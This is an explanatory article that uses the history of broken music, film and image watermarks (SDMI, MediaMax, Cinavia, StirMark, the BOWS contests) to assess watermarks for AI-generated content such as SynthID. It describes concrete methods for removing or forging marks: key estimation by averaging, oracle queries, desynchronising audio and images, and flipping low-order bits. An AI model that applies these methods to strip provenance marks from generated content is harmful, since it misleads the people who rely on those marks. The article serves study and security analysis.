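# What decades of broken media watermarks predict for marking AI output

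## What is a digital watermark, and what is it asked to prove about AI output?

A digital watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself (a picture, recording, film or text) that a matching program can later find. The word comes from papermaking. In the thirteenth century, mills began fixing thin wire patterns to their paper moulds, which left marks in the sheet that identified the mill. By the eighteenth century, makers of currency were using watermarks to deter counterfeiters. Musicians, film-makers and artists later used digital watermarks to protect their work from copying, as Zhao, Gunn and colleagues recount in *SoK* (2024), a survey of marks for AI-generated content.

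Watermarking is now also used to identify AI output. European Union law has required providers of generative systems to mark their output since August 2026, and some of the largest had started well before that. Google's system, SynthID, had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025, according to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of the image version. On 7 October 2026 Google opened a public website for checking files, which Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. The site covers photos, video and audio. It can find marks from the services of Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple's to follow, as Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*.

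Such a website tests a file for one particular signal, the watermark. It does not judge whether a picture looks artificial, so it answers a narrower question than many visitors will have in mind. Other programs try to judge that from statistical traces that generators leave behind. Zhao and colleagues put the error rates of these programs at one in a thousand or worse, measured on limited datasets, with no guarantee for unfamiliar material. A positive result from a watermark detector is evidence that the file passed through a program holding a particular secret, or was handled by someone able to imitate that program. The reader has to infer provenance, meaning where the content came from and what has happened to it since, from that evidence alone.

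### The parts of a system

A digital watermark is added to an item such as a photograph, which is stored as a long list of brightness values. A program called the embedder changes those values slightly, in a pattern fixed by a secret value called the key. Once the marked item is released, people compress, crop and edit it. To test a file later, someone runs a second program, the detector, which uses the file and the key to compute a score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector reports a mark.

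*Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) treats watermark detection as a statistical test between two hypotheses, that the image carries no mark and that it carries one. The detector's threshold sets the false alarm rate, which is the share of unmarked items wrongly reported as marked. The paper fixes this rate at one in a million. The opposite error is a miss, in which the detector fails to report a marked item. Moving the threshold to reduce one error increases the other.

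The simplest kind of watermark, called zero-bit, is either present or absent. A multi-bit watermark also carries a message, such as a model's number, a user's identity or a timestamp. Papers often use "watermark" loosely for several things, so *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the message, the codeword and the watermark itself. The codeword is a longer version of the message, with redundancy added to help it survive errors, and the watermark is the change made to the image.

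Researchers disagree about whether a watermark needs to carry a message to establish AI provenance. Gesny and Giboulot think that detecting the watermark is enough. They note a race to lengthen the message in recent systems, from 100 bits to 256 to 1,024, and would prefer a modest guarantee against false alarms that holds under every attack to a much stronger one that holds under only a few. Gowal and colleagues do need a message, because one scheme has to serve many models and outside customers. The SynthID version that Google supplies to partners carries 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel image.

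SynthID's image watermark is also post-hoc, meaning that the embedder adds it to the finished picture. Other schemes add the mark during generation, and some of those don't reduce image quality at all. Google accepted a small loss of quality because a post-hoc scheme works with every model Google has now or builds later.

### A detector worked by hand

An example item has 10,000 values, scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 10. The key is a secret list of 10,000 entries, half +1 and half −1, in random order. The embedder adds the list to the item, value by value. Engineers call this design spread spectrum, and Kirovski and Malvar (2003) develop it for music in *Spread-Spectrum Watermarking of Audio Signals*.

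To test a file, the detector multiplies each value by the corresponding entry of the secret list and averages the products:

score = (y₁w₁ + y₂w₂ + … + yₙwₙ) / n

In this formula, y stands for the values in the file, w stands for the pattern, and n is 10,000. In an unmarked file, the pattern is unrelated to the values, so positive and negative products nearly cancel and the score lies near 0, with a standard deviation of 10/√10,000, or 0.1. In a marked file, every value contains an extra w. Because w times w is always 1, each product is larger by exactly 1, so the score lies near 1 with the same standard deviation.

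With a threshold of 0.475, a detector wrongly flags an unmarked file only if it scores at least 4.75 standard deviations above the average for unmarked files, which happens about once in a million. It misses a marked file only if the file scores more than 5.25 standard deviations below the average for marked files, which happens about once in 13 million. Lowering the threshold to 0.31 would make misses even rarer but raise the false alarm rate to one in a thousand, the rate at which Gowal and colleagues compare SynthID with competing methods. A detector that checks ten billion unmarked images would wrongly flag about ten thousand of them with a threshold of 0.475 and ten million with a threshold of 0.31.

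The arithmetic works for any file with that spread of values, whatever the file shows, because the key is random. Zhao and colleagues' definition requires the false alarm rate to hold for any fixed item when the key is chosen at random, since otherwise the detector might flag some kinds of content more than others. There is no such formula for neural networks, so Google's researchers calibrate their threshold on large samples of marked and unmarked images.

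Anyone who learns the pattern can subtract it from a marked file, which restores the original exactly and drops the score back to about 0. They can also add it to a genuine photograph, which raises the score to about 1, and the detector can't distinguish the result from a file that the real embedder marked. Protection against both removal and forgery therefore depends on keeping the pattern secret. The article *Digital Watermarking Security* compares this to symmetric cryptography, because the embedder and detector share the same key.

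An attacker with a rough copy of a watermark pattern can do most of the damage possible with a perfect one, whereas a key to a good cipher is useless if one bit is wrong. *Watermarking Is Not Cryptography* (Cox, Doërr and Furon, 2006) cites practical studies in which a correlation of 0.4 with the true pattern (70 per cent of the signs right) was enough to remove a mark and keep good quality. In the example, an attacker subtracts such a copy at two and a half times the original strength, and the score again falls to about 0.

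### What a mark needs, and what each need costs

*Robustness* is how well a mark survives ordinary processing. The mark in the example survives noise well, but even a small shift breaks it. With random noise as large as the content itself, the marked file still scores about 1, and the detector misses the mark roughly once in 10,000 times. If every value moves one place along, as it might after a crop, each value is matched with the wrong sign and the score falls to about 0, although nobody could see or hear the difference. Kirovski and Malvar count this need for alignment among the method's main drawbacks. Their remedy is to repeat each element of the pattern over neighbouring stretches of time and frequency, and to try 105 different alignments in a typical search.

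*Security* is how well a scheme holds against someone who sets out to remove, read or forge the mark. In *Watermarking security part I*, Cayre, Fontaine and Furon (2005) take this division between security and robustness from the researcher T. Kalker, but warn that intent alone does not separate the two, because an attacker may simply compress the file in the hope of removing the mark. They measure security by the number of marked items an attacker must observe to estimate the key. By that measure, the example is weak if the embedder reuses its pattern. An attacker can average 28 unrelated marked files, position by position, which shrinks the content but keeps the pattern, and the signs of the averages then match the secret pattern in about 70 per cent of places. Doubling the strength of the pattern to ±2 makes the mark easier to detect after rough treatment, but cuts the number of files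 the attacker needs from 28 to 7. SynthID's designers make the pattern depend on the picture, so that a mark lifted from one image should not work on another.

*Imperceptibility* suffers from a stronger pattern too. The usual measure for images is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. Take the difference between the two versions at each pixel, square it, average the squares, and compare the result with the square of the largest possible pixel value, which is 255 in ordinary eight-bit images:

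PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / mean squared difference)

PSNR is measured in decibels, and a higher figure means a smaller change. A pattern of ±1 gives 48 decibels, and a pattern of ±2 gives 42, the level at which Gesny and Giboulot run their comparison. However, PSNR measures only the size of a change, and the same change may be invisible in gravel but visible in a clear sky. Gowal and colleagues therefore use it with caution, mostly to rank versions of their own system, and rely on people to judge whether a mark is visible. Raters look for flaws in single pictures, some marked and some not. If the rate of flaws does not differ significantly between the two groups, the team counts the mark as invisible.

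*Capacity* is the number of message bits a mark can carry. A watermarker could send four bits in the example by splitting the 10,000 values into four blocks of 2,500, then adding the pattern in a block for a 1 and subtracting it for a 0. Each bit would be misread about once in 3.5 million readings. With 100 blocks of 100 values, about 16 of the 100 bits would be misread even if nobody had edited the item. Error-correcting codes can repair much of this, but they use up part of the capacity. Gowal and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between robustness, quality and payload, and remark that large, robust marks are trivial to make if they can be visible.

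*Undetectability* means that nobody without the key can distinguish marked from unmarked content by any feasible computation, however many samples they request. This is stricter than requiring a change too small to notice, and the example fails it. Adding ±1 raises the variance of the values from 100 to 101, which chance variation hides in a single file. Over a hundred files, though, an observer who knows the normal variance can be practically certain that a mark is there, without knowing any of the pattern. Steganography, which hides the existence of a message, depends on undetectability. A company that announces its marks needs it less, although Zhao and colleagues point out that an undetectable mark cannot harm quality on any measure a computer can efficiently apply, since a measure that picked up the harm would also expose the mark.

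Robustness also conflicts with protection against forgery. If someone replaces 1,000 of the 10,000 values, which may be enough to put a different face in a picture, the score stays near 0.9. The detector still finds the provider's mark in an image that the provider's model never made. Zhao and colleagues suggest running two tests on the same mark, a tolerant one to detect AI origin and a strict one, which accepts only exact outputs, to decide whether a provider is to blame.

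### How much has to stay secret

In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should stay secure even when the opponent knows everything about it except the key. Cayre and colleagues apply this principle to watermarks. A designer may keep the method secret, but nobody can measure how much protection that gives, so a security assessment should assume that the attacker knows the method.

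The new neural watermarks fit this principle poorly. Gesny and Giboulot observe that the detectors lack a key in the classical sense, so anyone who obtains one can erase or copy marks. Google's researchers do not claim that their watermarks can withstand a fully informed attacker. They consider perfect security impossible. Since the company keeps its models private, they aim to make outside attacks too expensive to carry out in bulk.

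### Three jobs, three kinds of opponent

The music and film industries wanted marks that would stop copying. Encryption protects a song only until somebody plays it, because anyone can record the sound again. A mark can survive the re-recording, and a player that detects it can enforce the owner's rules. The attacker is the customer, who wants to remove the mark and owns the player that contains the detector. Kirovski and Malvar explain that with ordinary spread-spectrum marks, anyone who breaks open a single player can extract the secret pattern and recreate the unmarked original. They also cite an asymmetric design in which breaking one player does not compromise the others, and an attacker would have to break into more than 100,000 players to remove the mark from a two-hour film without leaving traces.

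When a watermark is used to trace a leak, the owner runs the detector. A studio gives each recipient a copy with a different mark, and if a copy leaks, the studio looks up whose it was. The attackers are dishonest recipients who want a copy that identifies none of them. Cox and colleagues describe how a group can compare its copies, see where they differ and blend them. In the example, averaging three copies with unrelated patterns leaves each pattern with a score near 0.33, below the threshold. But the studio still has the original film and can subtract it first, which removes nearly all the noise and makes the three patterns easy to find.

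AI providers use watermarks to show where content came from, and their detectors normally have to work without the unmarked original. Some attackers want to remove the mark, such as a student with a generated essay or a propagandist with a generated photograph. Others want to forge one, either to discredit a genuine photograph or to blame a provider for an image it never produced. Many users have no reason to do either. A firm that filters AI images out of its training data is dealing mostly with such people, and Zhao and colleagues think even a fragile mark is useful there.

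Providers often pair the watermark with cryptographically signed metadata that records what made or edited the file. The common standard for this metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The metadata is attached to the file rather than embedded in the picture or sound, so it is lost whenever software saves the content without it.

Deciding who should hold the detector is harder for provenance than for copying or leaks. A mark that only the provider can test for is no use to a newspaper or a court, but a detector that anyone can download gives attackers what they need. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that Google lets outsiders submit files through a public website without giving them the program, and bars bulk queries.

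## What happened to the watermarks of the music and film industries?

In September 2000 the music industry put watermark detectors behind a public website, much as Google does now, and invited anyone to defeat them. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a forum of more than 180 record labels, electronics makers and other companies, was choosing a watermark that music players would check for. "Attack the proposed technologies. Crack them," it wrote in an open letter. The letter and the contest rules appear in *Felten v. RIAA* (2001), a court complaint that some of the contestants later filed with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group.

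### The SDMI challenge

People swapped music online as compressed files, and SDMI wanted players to reject those files. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Craver, McGregor and colleagues infer that SDMI planned to give each song a robust mark that survives compression and a fragile mark that compression damages. A player would reject a song if it found the robust mark but the fragile one was damaged.

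The contest lasted about three weeks and covered six technologies, labelled A to F. Four (A, B, C and F) were watermarks. SDMI intended the other two to stop people from separating a track from its CD. For each watermark, it released three two-minute clips: a song without the mark, the same song with the mark, and a marked version of a different song. Contestants had to produce a version of the third clip that sounded the same but no longer set off the detector. They did not receive the embedder, the detector or a description of either.

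Contestants sent their attempts to an automatic tester, called the oracle, which emailed them if the mark was gone and the sound was still acceptable. In *Statement Regarding the SDMI Challenge*, Horns (2000) relays one team's complaint that the oracle didn't explain failures, so contestants could not tell whether the mark had survived or the sound had suffered too much. The team added that anyone who owned a real player would have a faster and more informative test at home.

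SDMI offered $10,000 for each technology, shared among those who broke it, if they signed over their rights to the method and kept it secret. A team from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox, led by the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, gave up the money to keep the right to publish.

### How the four marks fell

It helped the team most to have one song both with and without the mark. They needed almost no knowledge of how technology A's mark worked. They cut the two versions into short slices, computed the frequencies in each slice, and divided the marked values by the unmarked ones. The ratios showed how the embedder had changed the song. The team then reversed that change in the third clip, slice by slice, and the oracle accepted the altered clip.

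To find out how the watermark did work, they plotted the change over a fiftieth of a second of music and saw two regular ripples between about 8,000 and 16,000 hertz, of the kind a faint echo produces. That was enough for them to search the patent records, where they found a matching scheme. Its owner, Aris, had since become part of Verance, a watermarking company in San Diego. With a hint from the patent, they worked out that the echoes jumped among six delays, roughly a quarter of a millisecond apart, in a pattern that seemed to repeat every 16 slices of music. This pattern appeared to be the key. Craver and colleagues remark that Kerckhoffs's warning against relying on a secret method is doubly true when the method is patented.

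In technology B, the comparison showed narrow gaps in the sound near 2,800 and 3,500 hertz, and the team filled them with random values. In technology C, it showed short bursts near 1,350 hertz. Filtering out that band defeated the detector, as did shifting the clip's pitch by about a quarter-tone.

To attack technology F, the team made the music run slightly ahead and behind in a slow cycle, never by more than 27 samples, or 0.6 milliseconds. They describe no analysis of this watermark, and the attack did not need one because it disrupts any detector that requires exact alignment.

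The team had less information about the two CD technologies, D and E. SDMI supplied no music for E, so the team did not analyze it. D added a twentieth of a second of very quiet sound to each disc to prove that its table of contents was genuine. The team found only 16 bits of information in that sound, repeated five times, which allows 65,536 different values. They could not confirm an attack because the oracle for D rejected even SDMI's own correct examples.

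### What SDMI disputed

SDMI required an attack that passed the oracle to also satisfy expert listeners, whom the industry called "golden ears", and then work on other songs. According to the summary of the testing committee's report in Linux Today's *Salon*, attacks on all three watermarks still in the contest had passed the oracle. The attack on Verance's mark then failed the listening test by two votes to one, and the attack on Blue Spike's mark failed on one or two of three other songs.

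Leonardo Chiariglione, SDMI's executive director, said in November that three of the six technologies had apparently survived the hacker test and that a vendor had withdrawn another (BetaNews, *SDMI Says At Least Three Technologies Survived Hacker Test*, 2000). SDMI eventually recognised two successful attacks among 447 submissions, both against the same technology (Hits Daily Double, *SDMI AWARDS COMPUTER HACKERS*).

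Felten's team had declined the second round. It offered no oracle and no unmarked music, so they expected to learn nothing from it, and they thought it was a poor way to test whether a first success could be repeated. The Register's *Uni team claims SDMI cracked, and 'inherently vulnerable'* quotes their reasons. The team conceded that the sound quality of their results was still in debate. Both attacks on watermark C passed the listeners known as golden ears, but for A, B and F the team reports only that the oracle accepted the results.

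SDMI counted entries that met its rules for a prize, but a company about to build a watermark into millions of players needs to know what the best attacker could do with more time and more marked music. The team had better evidence on that question. Three weeks and three clips per mark had been enough to defeat every watermark detector, and a split vote among three listeners is weak support for calling Verance's mark unbroken.

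### The threat and the withdrawn paper

A workshop on information hiding accepted the team's paper for presentation in Pittsburgh on 26 April 2001. Felten sent an advance copy to Verance, whose chief technology officer, Joseph Winograd, objected to its detailed measurements. On 9 April Matthew Oppenheim, an executive of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) and secretary of SDMI, warned Felten in a letter that publication could expose the team to action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law against circumventing copy protection. He argued that the contest rules had permitted attacks on the sample files but not disclosure of the results, and noted that Verance's mark was already in commercial use.

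Winograd then sent 25 requests for changes. The researchers said in the complaint that more than half concerned technologies that were not Verance's. The workshop's organisers first demanded a written agreement between the parties, then decided two days before the talk that it could go ahead. The authors withdrew anyway. Felten (2001) told the audience in Pittsburgh that the authors, the organisers and their employers had been threatened, and that litigation is costly whatever its merits. By then a website had posted Oppenheim's letter and the full paper, which it had received from an anonymous source.

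In June the team sued for a ruling that publication was lawful. The industry promised not to take action over the talk, and Scott Craver presented the paper at the USENIX Security Symposium in Washington that August. IT World Canada reported that Felten called this a partial victory because the promise did not cover the team's later work. A federal judge dismissed the suit in November. According to EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002), the team decided not to appeal after the government stated that the law did not apply to scientists studying access controls. The threat delayed formal publication by nearly four months but did not make the watermarks any stronger.

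SDMI gave up the new screening system in May 2001. It kept an earlier Verance watermark, which more than 40 companies had licensed, according to Stereophile's *Verance Reconfirmed as SDMI Standard*. The watermarks had failed in testing, and the business arrangement ended before any player had to rely on them.

### MediaMax: a mark on 20 million CDs

The record company Sony BMG did sell watermarked CDs. It shipped MediaMax, a copy-protection system from a small company called SunnComm, on more than 20 million CDs across 37 titles. A music CD has to work in ordinary players, so the protection came from software that the disc installed on Windows computers. The software checked every disc for a watermark in the music and, if it found one, garbled the sound for all programs except its own player.

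Halderman and Felten, in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, recorded which parts of a disc SunnComm's MediaMax software read. It read a tiny stretch of sound about five seconds into each track, so the mark had to be there. Velvet Revolver's album *Contraband* happened to be released with MediaMax in America, another company's protection in Europe, and no protection in Japan. The music on the European and Japanese discs was identical, but the American version differed slightly in certain places. The researchers studied those differences, made their own marked discs, and tested their understanding of the mark by running SunnComm's software on them.

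Each track contained 30 clusters of 288 altered samples, with the mark hidden in the three least significant bits of each sample. A detector needed only one intact cluster in the stretch it read. Of a cluster's 288 hidden bits, 64 had fixed values, 192 fell into 32 groups of six in which any one bit determined the other five, and the last 32 could take any value. Random bits would meet these conditions about once in 2²²⁴ tries, so false alarms were hardly a concern.

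The same exactness made the mark very easy to remove. Changing the lowest bit of one well-chosen sample in each cluster, 30 changes per track, hid the mark with almost no effect on the sound. Someone who knew nothing about the design could remove it by converting the music to MP3 and back, with a small loss of quality.

The mark was also easy to forge, because an attacker could copy the three lowest bits of every sample in the marked stretch onto another recording without understanding the pattern. SunnComm had a commercial reason to prevent this, since a rival label that could forge the mark would benefit from SunnComm's installed software without paying. A digital signature calculated from the music and hidden elsewhere in the track would not have made the mark harder to erase, but Halderman and Felten point out that it would have stopped forgers.

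Most people who wanted to copy a disc could ignore the watermark. Holding down the Shift key while inserting the disc kept the MediaMax software from loading, and on Macs it did not start by itself. MediaMax also installed its driver before asking for consent and left it there if the user refused. Halderman and Felten attribute this partly to incentives, since a start-up like SunnComm had less reputation to lose than a record label and gained from every computer its software reached. Public anger in late 2005, first over a second Sony BMG system called XCP and then over both, led to lawsuits and a recall of the XCP discs.

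### The DVD mark that never arrived

The film industry started earlier and planned more carefully. Film discs already had encryption, and a few bits in the video file indicated whether a recorder could make a copy. Those bits are easy to strip out, and they are lost when the picture passes through an analogue cable. *Copy Protection for DVD Video* (Bloom, Cox and colleagues, 1999) describes a plan to put the same instructions into the picture as a watermark. The mark would indicate whether a film could be copied freely, once, or never. A recorder would not copy a film marked "never", and a player would not play one from a home-recorded disc.

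The designers aimed at casual copying, under the motto "keeping honest people honest", because a detector strong enough to stop determined attackers would have cost too much for a household player. They also saw that the mark would have no effect on machines without a detector, so they relied on licensing. Manufacturers needed a licence to build a machine that could unscramble commercial discs, and its terms would require them to check for the watermark as well. Manufacturers had less reason to accept those terms once programs for unscrambling discs spread on the internet. Iwamura, Sugaya and colleagues, in *Video Watermark*, an account from the electronics maker Pioneer, blame a software player whose manufacturer had failed to protect its secrets.

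Pioneer's engineers report a target of at most one false alarm in a trillion detections. Such a strict target makes sense for a detector built into every player. If a hundred million players each ran a thousand tests a day, together they would wrongly block about one disc every ten days. At the rate of one in a million that Gesny and Giboulot use for images, they would make 100,000 mistakes a day.

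Eleven groups submitted designs for a DVD watermark in 1997, and mergers reduced the field to two camps. One consisted of IBM, NEC, Sony, Hitachi and Pioneer, the other of Philips, Macrovision and Digimarc. Independent tests produced no clear winner, and the two camps could not settle their patent claims. In May 2001 all of these companies except IBM agreed to combine their technologies. The DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), which licenses the discs' encryption, missed its own deadline of 1 August 2002 for choosing a mark.

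CDRinfo's *Industry blamed for missing content-protection deadline* records conflicting explanations from people in the industry. Brad Hunt, of the film studios' trade association, said that the computer industry had withdrawn its support at the last moment. Sources in the computer and electronics industries said that none of the proposals had proved workable after months of testing. Marlin Blizinsky, a Microsoft lawyer on the DVD CCA's board, had voted no because of the cost and the effect on users' machines. He said that one early proposal would have left Microsoft's Xbox unable to play DVDs. Outsiders could not check these accounts because the DVD CCA had forbidden its directors to discuss the decision. Its *News Archive* shows that it was still inviting proposals in October 2005.

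The business arrangement failed because the studios would have gained from the mark, while the manufacturers would have paid for the detectors and dealt with customers whose discs did not play. No public attack ever tested the combined design.

### Cinavia: a mark that lasted

The DVD companies had not managed to agree on a watermark that players had to check for, but Verance later obtained one for Blu-ray. Its mark, Cinavia, is in the soundtrack. The consortium that licenses Blu-ray's copy protection approved it for discs in February 2006, according to Widescreen Review (2007). All new Blu-ray players have had to include a Cinavia detector since February 2012, according to Philips' *What is Cinavia from Verance and how does it work?* (2017). If a player detects that a soundtrack comes from a cinema print or a copied commercial disc, it stops and displays an error message.

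The Cinavia signal was robust. AnandTech's *Cinavia DRM* describes trials with copied films on a PlayStation 3. One clip, from *The Wolfman*, had very noisy sound, probably because somebody had recorded it with a microphone. The console still detected the mark and stopped the film within seconds. KitGuru reported that copiers had also tried changing formats, compressing and re-encoding the sound, but none of this had removed the mark.

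The easiest way around Cinavia was to use a different player. Only makers of licensed Blu-ray players had to include the detector, so a computer or a $40 media box would play the same copy without interruption. AnandTech concluded that committed pirates would hardly notice Cinavia. It was a bigger nuisance for people who had bought a disc and wanted to play their own backup on a Blu-ray player.

TechSpot's *Clever anti piracy tech Cinavia finally gets beaten* reports that the makers of a program called DVD-Ranger later began selling a tool that removed the mark from the soundtrack without changing the picture, supposedly with no audible difference. No listening test accompanied that claim. A rival program also removed the mark, but only by converting the sound to a lower-quality format, and one listener who compared samples heard a warbling echo.

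Cinavia's signal therefore survived for years while every new licensed player contained a detector, as the licence required. Its weakness was that many other devices could play a film without checking for the mark. People who only wanted to watch a copy could use one of those devices and had little reason to attack the mark, which may help explain why it lasted.

### Tracing a leak

Watermarks have also been used to trace leaked films to individuals. Film studios send awards voters "screeners", advance copies of new films, and can mark each voter's copy differently. In January 2004, a screener of *Something's Gotta Give* appeared on the internet. Investigators used its hidden marks to trace it to the copy sent to Carmine Caridi, an actor and a member of the Academy that awards the Oscars. Caridi had been passing his tapes to an acquaintance in Illinois, who copied them. The Academy expelled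 Caridi that February.

The watermark worked, and so did the system for using it, because the studio had a list of recipients and did not need players to do anything. However, the mark identified only the person who had received the tape. Finding the man who had made the copies took further investigation.

Caridi's tapes carried a single recipient's mark. Recipients are harder to trace when they compare and blend their copies, a practice called collusion. Wherever two copies differ, they can choose either version, and if the marks are just serial numbers, the mixture may point to an innocent person.

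The colluders see nothing to change where all their copies agree, so the shared value passes into the leaked copy. Gábor Tardos, a Hungarian mathematician, designed a code in 2003 that uses this fact. The studio picks many places in the film that can each hold a 0 or a 1. For each place, it secretly chooses a probability *p*, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each recipient a 1 there with that probability.

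When a copy leaks, the studio scores every recipient on the places where the copy contains a 1. A recipient who also had a 1 at such a place gains √((1 − p)/p) points, and one who had a 0 loses √(p/(1 − p)). If *p* is 0.1, a recipient with a 1 gains three points and one with a 0 loses a third of a point. An innocent person has a one-in-ten chance of the gain and a nine-in-ten chance of the loss, which average out to zero. The colluders' combined score keeps rising, because the leaked copy can only be made from what they had. The studio accuses anyone whose score passes a set threshold.

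Tardos proved that the following number of places is enough:

m = 100 × c² × ln(1/ε)

Here *m* is the length of the code, *c* is the largest number of colluders it has to withstand, and *ε* is the probability of accusing any particular innocent person. The logarithm is rounded up to a whole number. For three colluders and a one-in-a-million risk, the code needs 100 × 9 × 14, or 12,600 places. For ten colluders at the same risk, it needs 140,000. A two-hour film has about 173,000 frames, so it would have to carry one place of the first code every 14 frames, or almost one place of the second in every frame. With 6,000 recipients, the chance of accusing anyone innocent would be at most 0.6 per cent.

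Later researchers reduced the constant from 100 to about 5 for large groups, but Tardos had proved that the length of any such code must grow with *c*², so doubling the number of colluders requires a code about four times as long.

The proof assumes that colluders leave a place alone when their copies agree there, and that the studio can read each place correctly in the leaked copy. Real colluders can also blur, compress or re-record the film, which damages places they have not identified. In *How Watermarks Fail*, an essay on Freedom to Tinker, Felten acknowledges the theory but says its assumptions rarely hold in practice.

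### Felten's conditions

In that essay, written in 2006, Felten set out when watermarks are likely to work. They work best when everyone gets the same version of the file, the location of the mark is secret, and no device available to the public can detect it. For example, a company might mark everything it releases and then monitor radio, television and the internet for its own material. A mark that consumer devices check for is much weaker, because people can take the device apart or use it to test their attempts at removal. Felten ranks individually marked copies lower still, because recipients can compare them, and lowest of all when the method of reading the mark is published.

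MediaMax broke all three conditions. The same album was on sale with and without the mark, and every protected disc came with a detector, which showed the researchers where to look. SDMI's contest supplied a matching pair of clips and an oracle, and the finished system would have put a detector in every player. The attack on technology F shows how much a detector alone helps an attacker. The team defeated that mark without having to locate it, but they could not have known they had succeeded without the oracle. The DVD mark, which never reached the shops, would have had the same weakness.

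Cinavia fits the ranking less well. Every new licensed player contained its detector, yet no removal tool went on sale for years. Felten's conditions describe what an attacker can do, but they are little help in predicting how many people will bother to remove a watermark when they can use another player instead.

Screeners are the other exception. Felten ranks individually marked copies below Cinavia's kind of system, but Caridi was caught through a screener's mark. He had only his own copies to pass on and no detector to test them with. A group of voters who pooled their tapes would have been much harder to catch. None of the five systems met all three of Felten's conditions, so their history supports his warnings about weak designs but cannot confirm that his best case is as strong as he thought.

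## Are today's image and audio watermarks harder to remove than the old ones?

Today's watermarks survive ordinary handling much better than those of the 1990s. Developers now train them on pictures that have been cropped, rotated and compressed, which has largely fixed a weakness that a free program exposed in 1997. There is less evidence of progress against deliberate removal. In a direct comparison published in 2026, an image watermark from 2008 withstood well-informed attackers better than two modern ones.

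### StirMark and the bent picture

An attack that made the music run slightly ahead and behind defeated SDMI's technology F. Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn, at Cambridge, had used the same idea a few years earlier in *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems* (1998). They cut a recording into chunks of 500 samples and deleted or repeated one sample at random in each. The change was almost inaudible, even in classical music, but it moved the marked samples away from where the detector checked for them. A refined version altered up to one sample in 50 of a voice recording without any audible effect. They similarly deleted some columns of pixels and duplicated others in a picture marked with a program called SysCoP, keeping its size the same, and SysCoP's detector found no valid mark.

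Markus Kuhn then wrote StirMark, a general tool for pictures, and gave it away. It imitates printing a picture on a good printer and scanning it back in. It stretches, shears, shifts and rotates the picture by small random amounts, recalculates the pixels, and adds a slight error to their values. A stronger version also bends the picture, moving pixels most at the centre and hardly at all at the borders, then adds fine ripples and applies medium JPEG compression. One pass is practically unnoticeable, but several in a row visibly degrade the picture.

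The earlier example of 10,000 values shows why bending is so damaging. Suppose those values form a picture 100 pixels square. Shifting the whole picture by one pixel ruins the score, as before, but a detector can recover it by trying every shift of up to five pixels in each direction, 121 in all. At the right shift, the score returns to 1, ten standard deviations above the average for an unmarked file.

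Bending shifts each part of the picture differently. Suppose it leaves 25 patches of 400 pixels, each with its own shift. A single correction realigns only about one patch, so the score stays near 0.04. Trying every combination of shifts would take about 10⁵² tests. The detector could align each patch separately, but within one patch the score has a standard deviation of 10/√400, or 0.5, so the correct shift's expected score is only two standard deviations above that of a wrong shift. The best of the 120 wrong shifts will usually score higher by chance.

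Petitcolas and colleagues marked a photograph of King's College Chapel with a scheme from NEC. A program called StirMark cut the match between the original mark and the extracted one from 21.08 to 3.74, well below the detector's threshold. Kuhn (1997), in *StirMark*, reported that the program defeated every marking tool he could find, more or less reliably, especially when he compressed the picture afterwards. He proposed it as a minimum test. Dugelay and Petitcolas (2000) still counted random geometric changes among the real difficulties for watermarking software.

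Many of the schemes could survive rotation, resizing or compression on its own but failed when StirMark combined several mild changes. A person who prints, scans and emails a picture might make similar changes without thinking about watermarks, so the failures showed poor robustness as well as poor security.

Another attack in the same paper could only be deliberate. The researchers cut a marked picture into small tiles and wrote a web page that displayed them side by side. Visitors saw the original picture unchanged, but a program searching the web for marks downloaded the tiles one at a time, and no tile contained enough of the pattern to detect. Petitcolas and colleagues left open whether there is any watermark that nobody can remove with a suitable distortion. Later researchers addressed that question with proofs of removability.

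### The first BOWS contest

StirMark relied on visual inspection to decide whether a picture was still good enough. The Break Our Watermarking System (BOWS) contest instead measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). ECRYPT, a European research network in cryptology, ran the contest from 15 December 2005 to 15 June 2006. Entrants received three marked greyscale pictures, each 512 pixels square, and could submit altered versions to an online detector. They had to erase the mark from all three while keeping the PSNR above 30 decibels, and the highest average PSNR won. The organisers kept the watermarking method secret for the first three months and then published it.

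*Lessons from the BOWS Contest* (Westfeld, 2006) reports that nobody qualified in the first six weeks of the contest, and its measurements show why. The mark disappeared only after Westfeld added enough noise to push the PSNR below 20 decibels. When he darkened a picture to about a hundredth of its brightness, leaving only four shades of near-black, the detector still found the mark.

Rotating the pictures by 0.2 to 0.5 degrees erased the watermark. In pictures of this size, a 0.2-degree turn moves the pixels at the middle of each edge by about one pixel. Eight years after the StirMark results came out, a well-designed mark still depended on alignment.

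The rules disqualified that attack, because PSNR compares pictures pixel by pixel and penalises any movement heavily. The rotated pictures scored between 22.9 and 28.9 decibels. Westfeld shifted a photograph sideways by one pixel, which few people would notice, and it scored 19.84. A version with obvious damage to the sky scored 30.83 and would have passed. The contest measured how much an attacker has to change the pixel values, which can differ greatly from how much a viewer notices.

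Scott Craver, who had presented the SDMI paper in 2001, led the team that won the secret phase, with an average of 39.22 decibels. *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle* (Craver, Atakli and Yu, 2007) explains how the team used the detector's answers to work out which frequencies carried the mark. In one picture they then needed to amplify only four of 49,152 values. Westfeld won the second phase with 58.07 decibels, after about 100,000 queries for each picture. He left roughly 95 per cent of the pixels untouched and changed none by more than four grey levels out of 255. These changes were too small to see, but they defeated a mark that had survived near-total darkening of the picture.

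### Broken Arrows

The second contest ran from 17 July 2007 to 17 April 2008, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Break Our Watermarking System 2nd Ed*. In *Broken Arrows*, Furon and Bas (2008) describe the zero-bit watermark they built for the contest.

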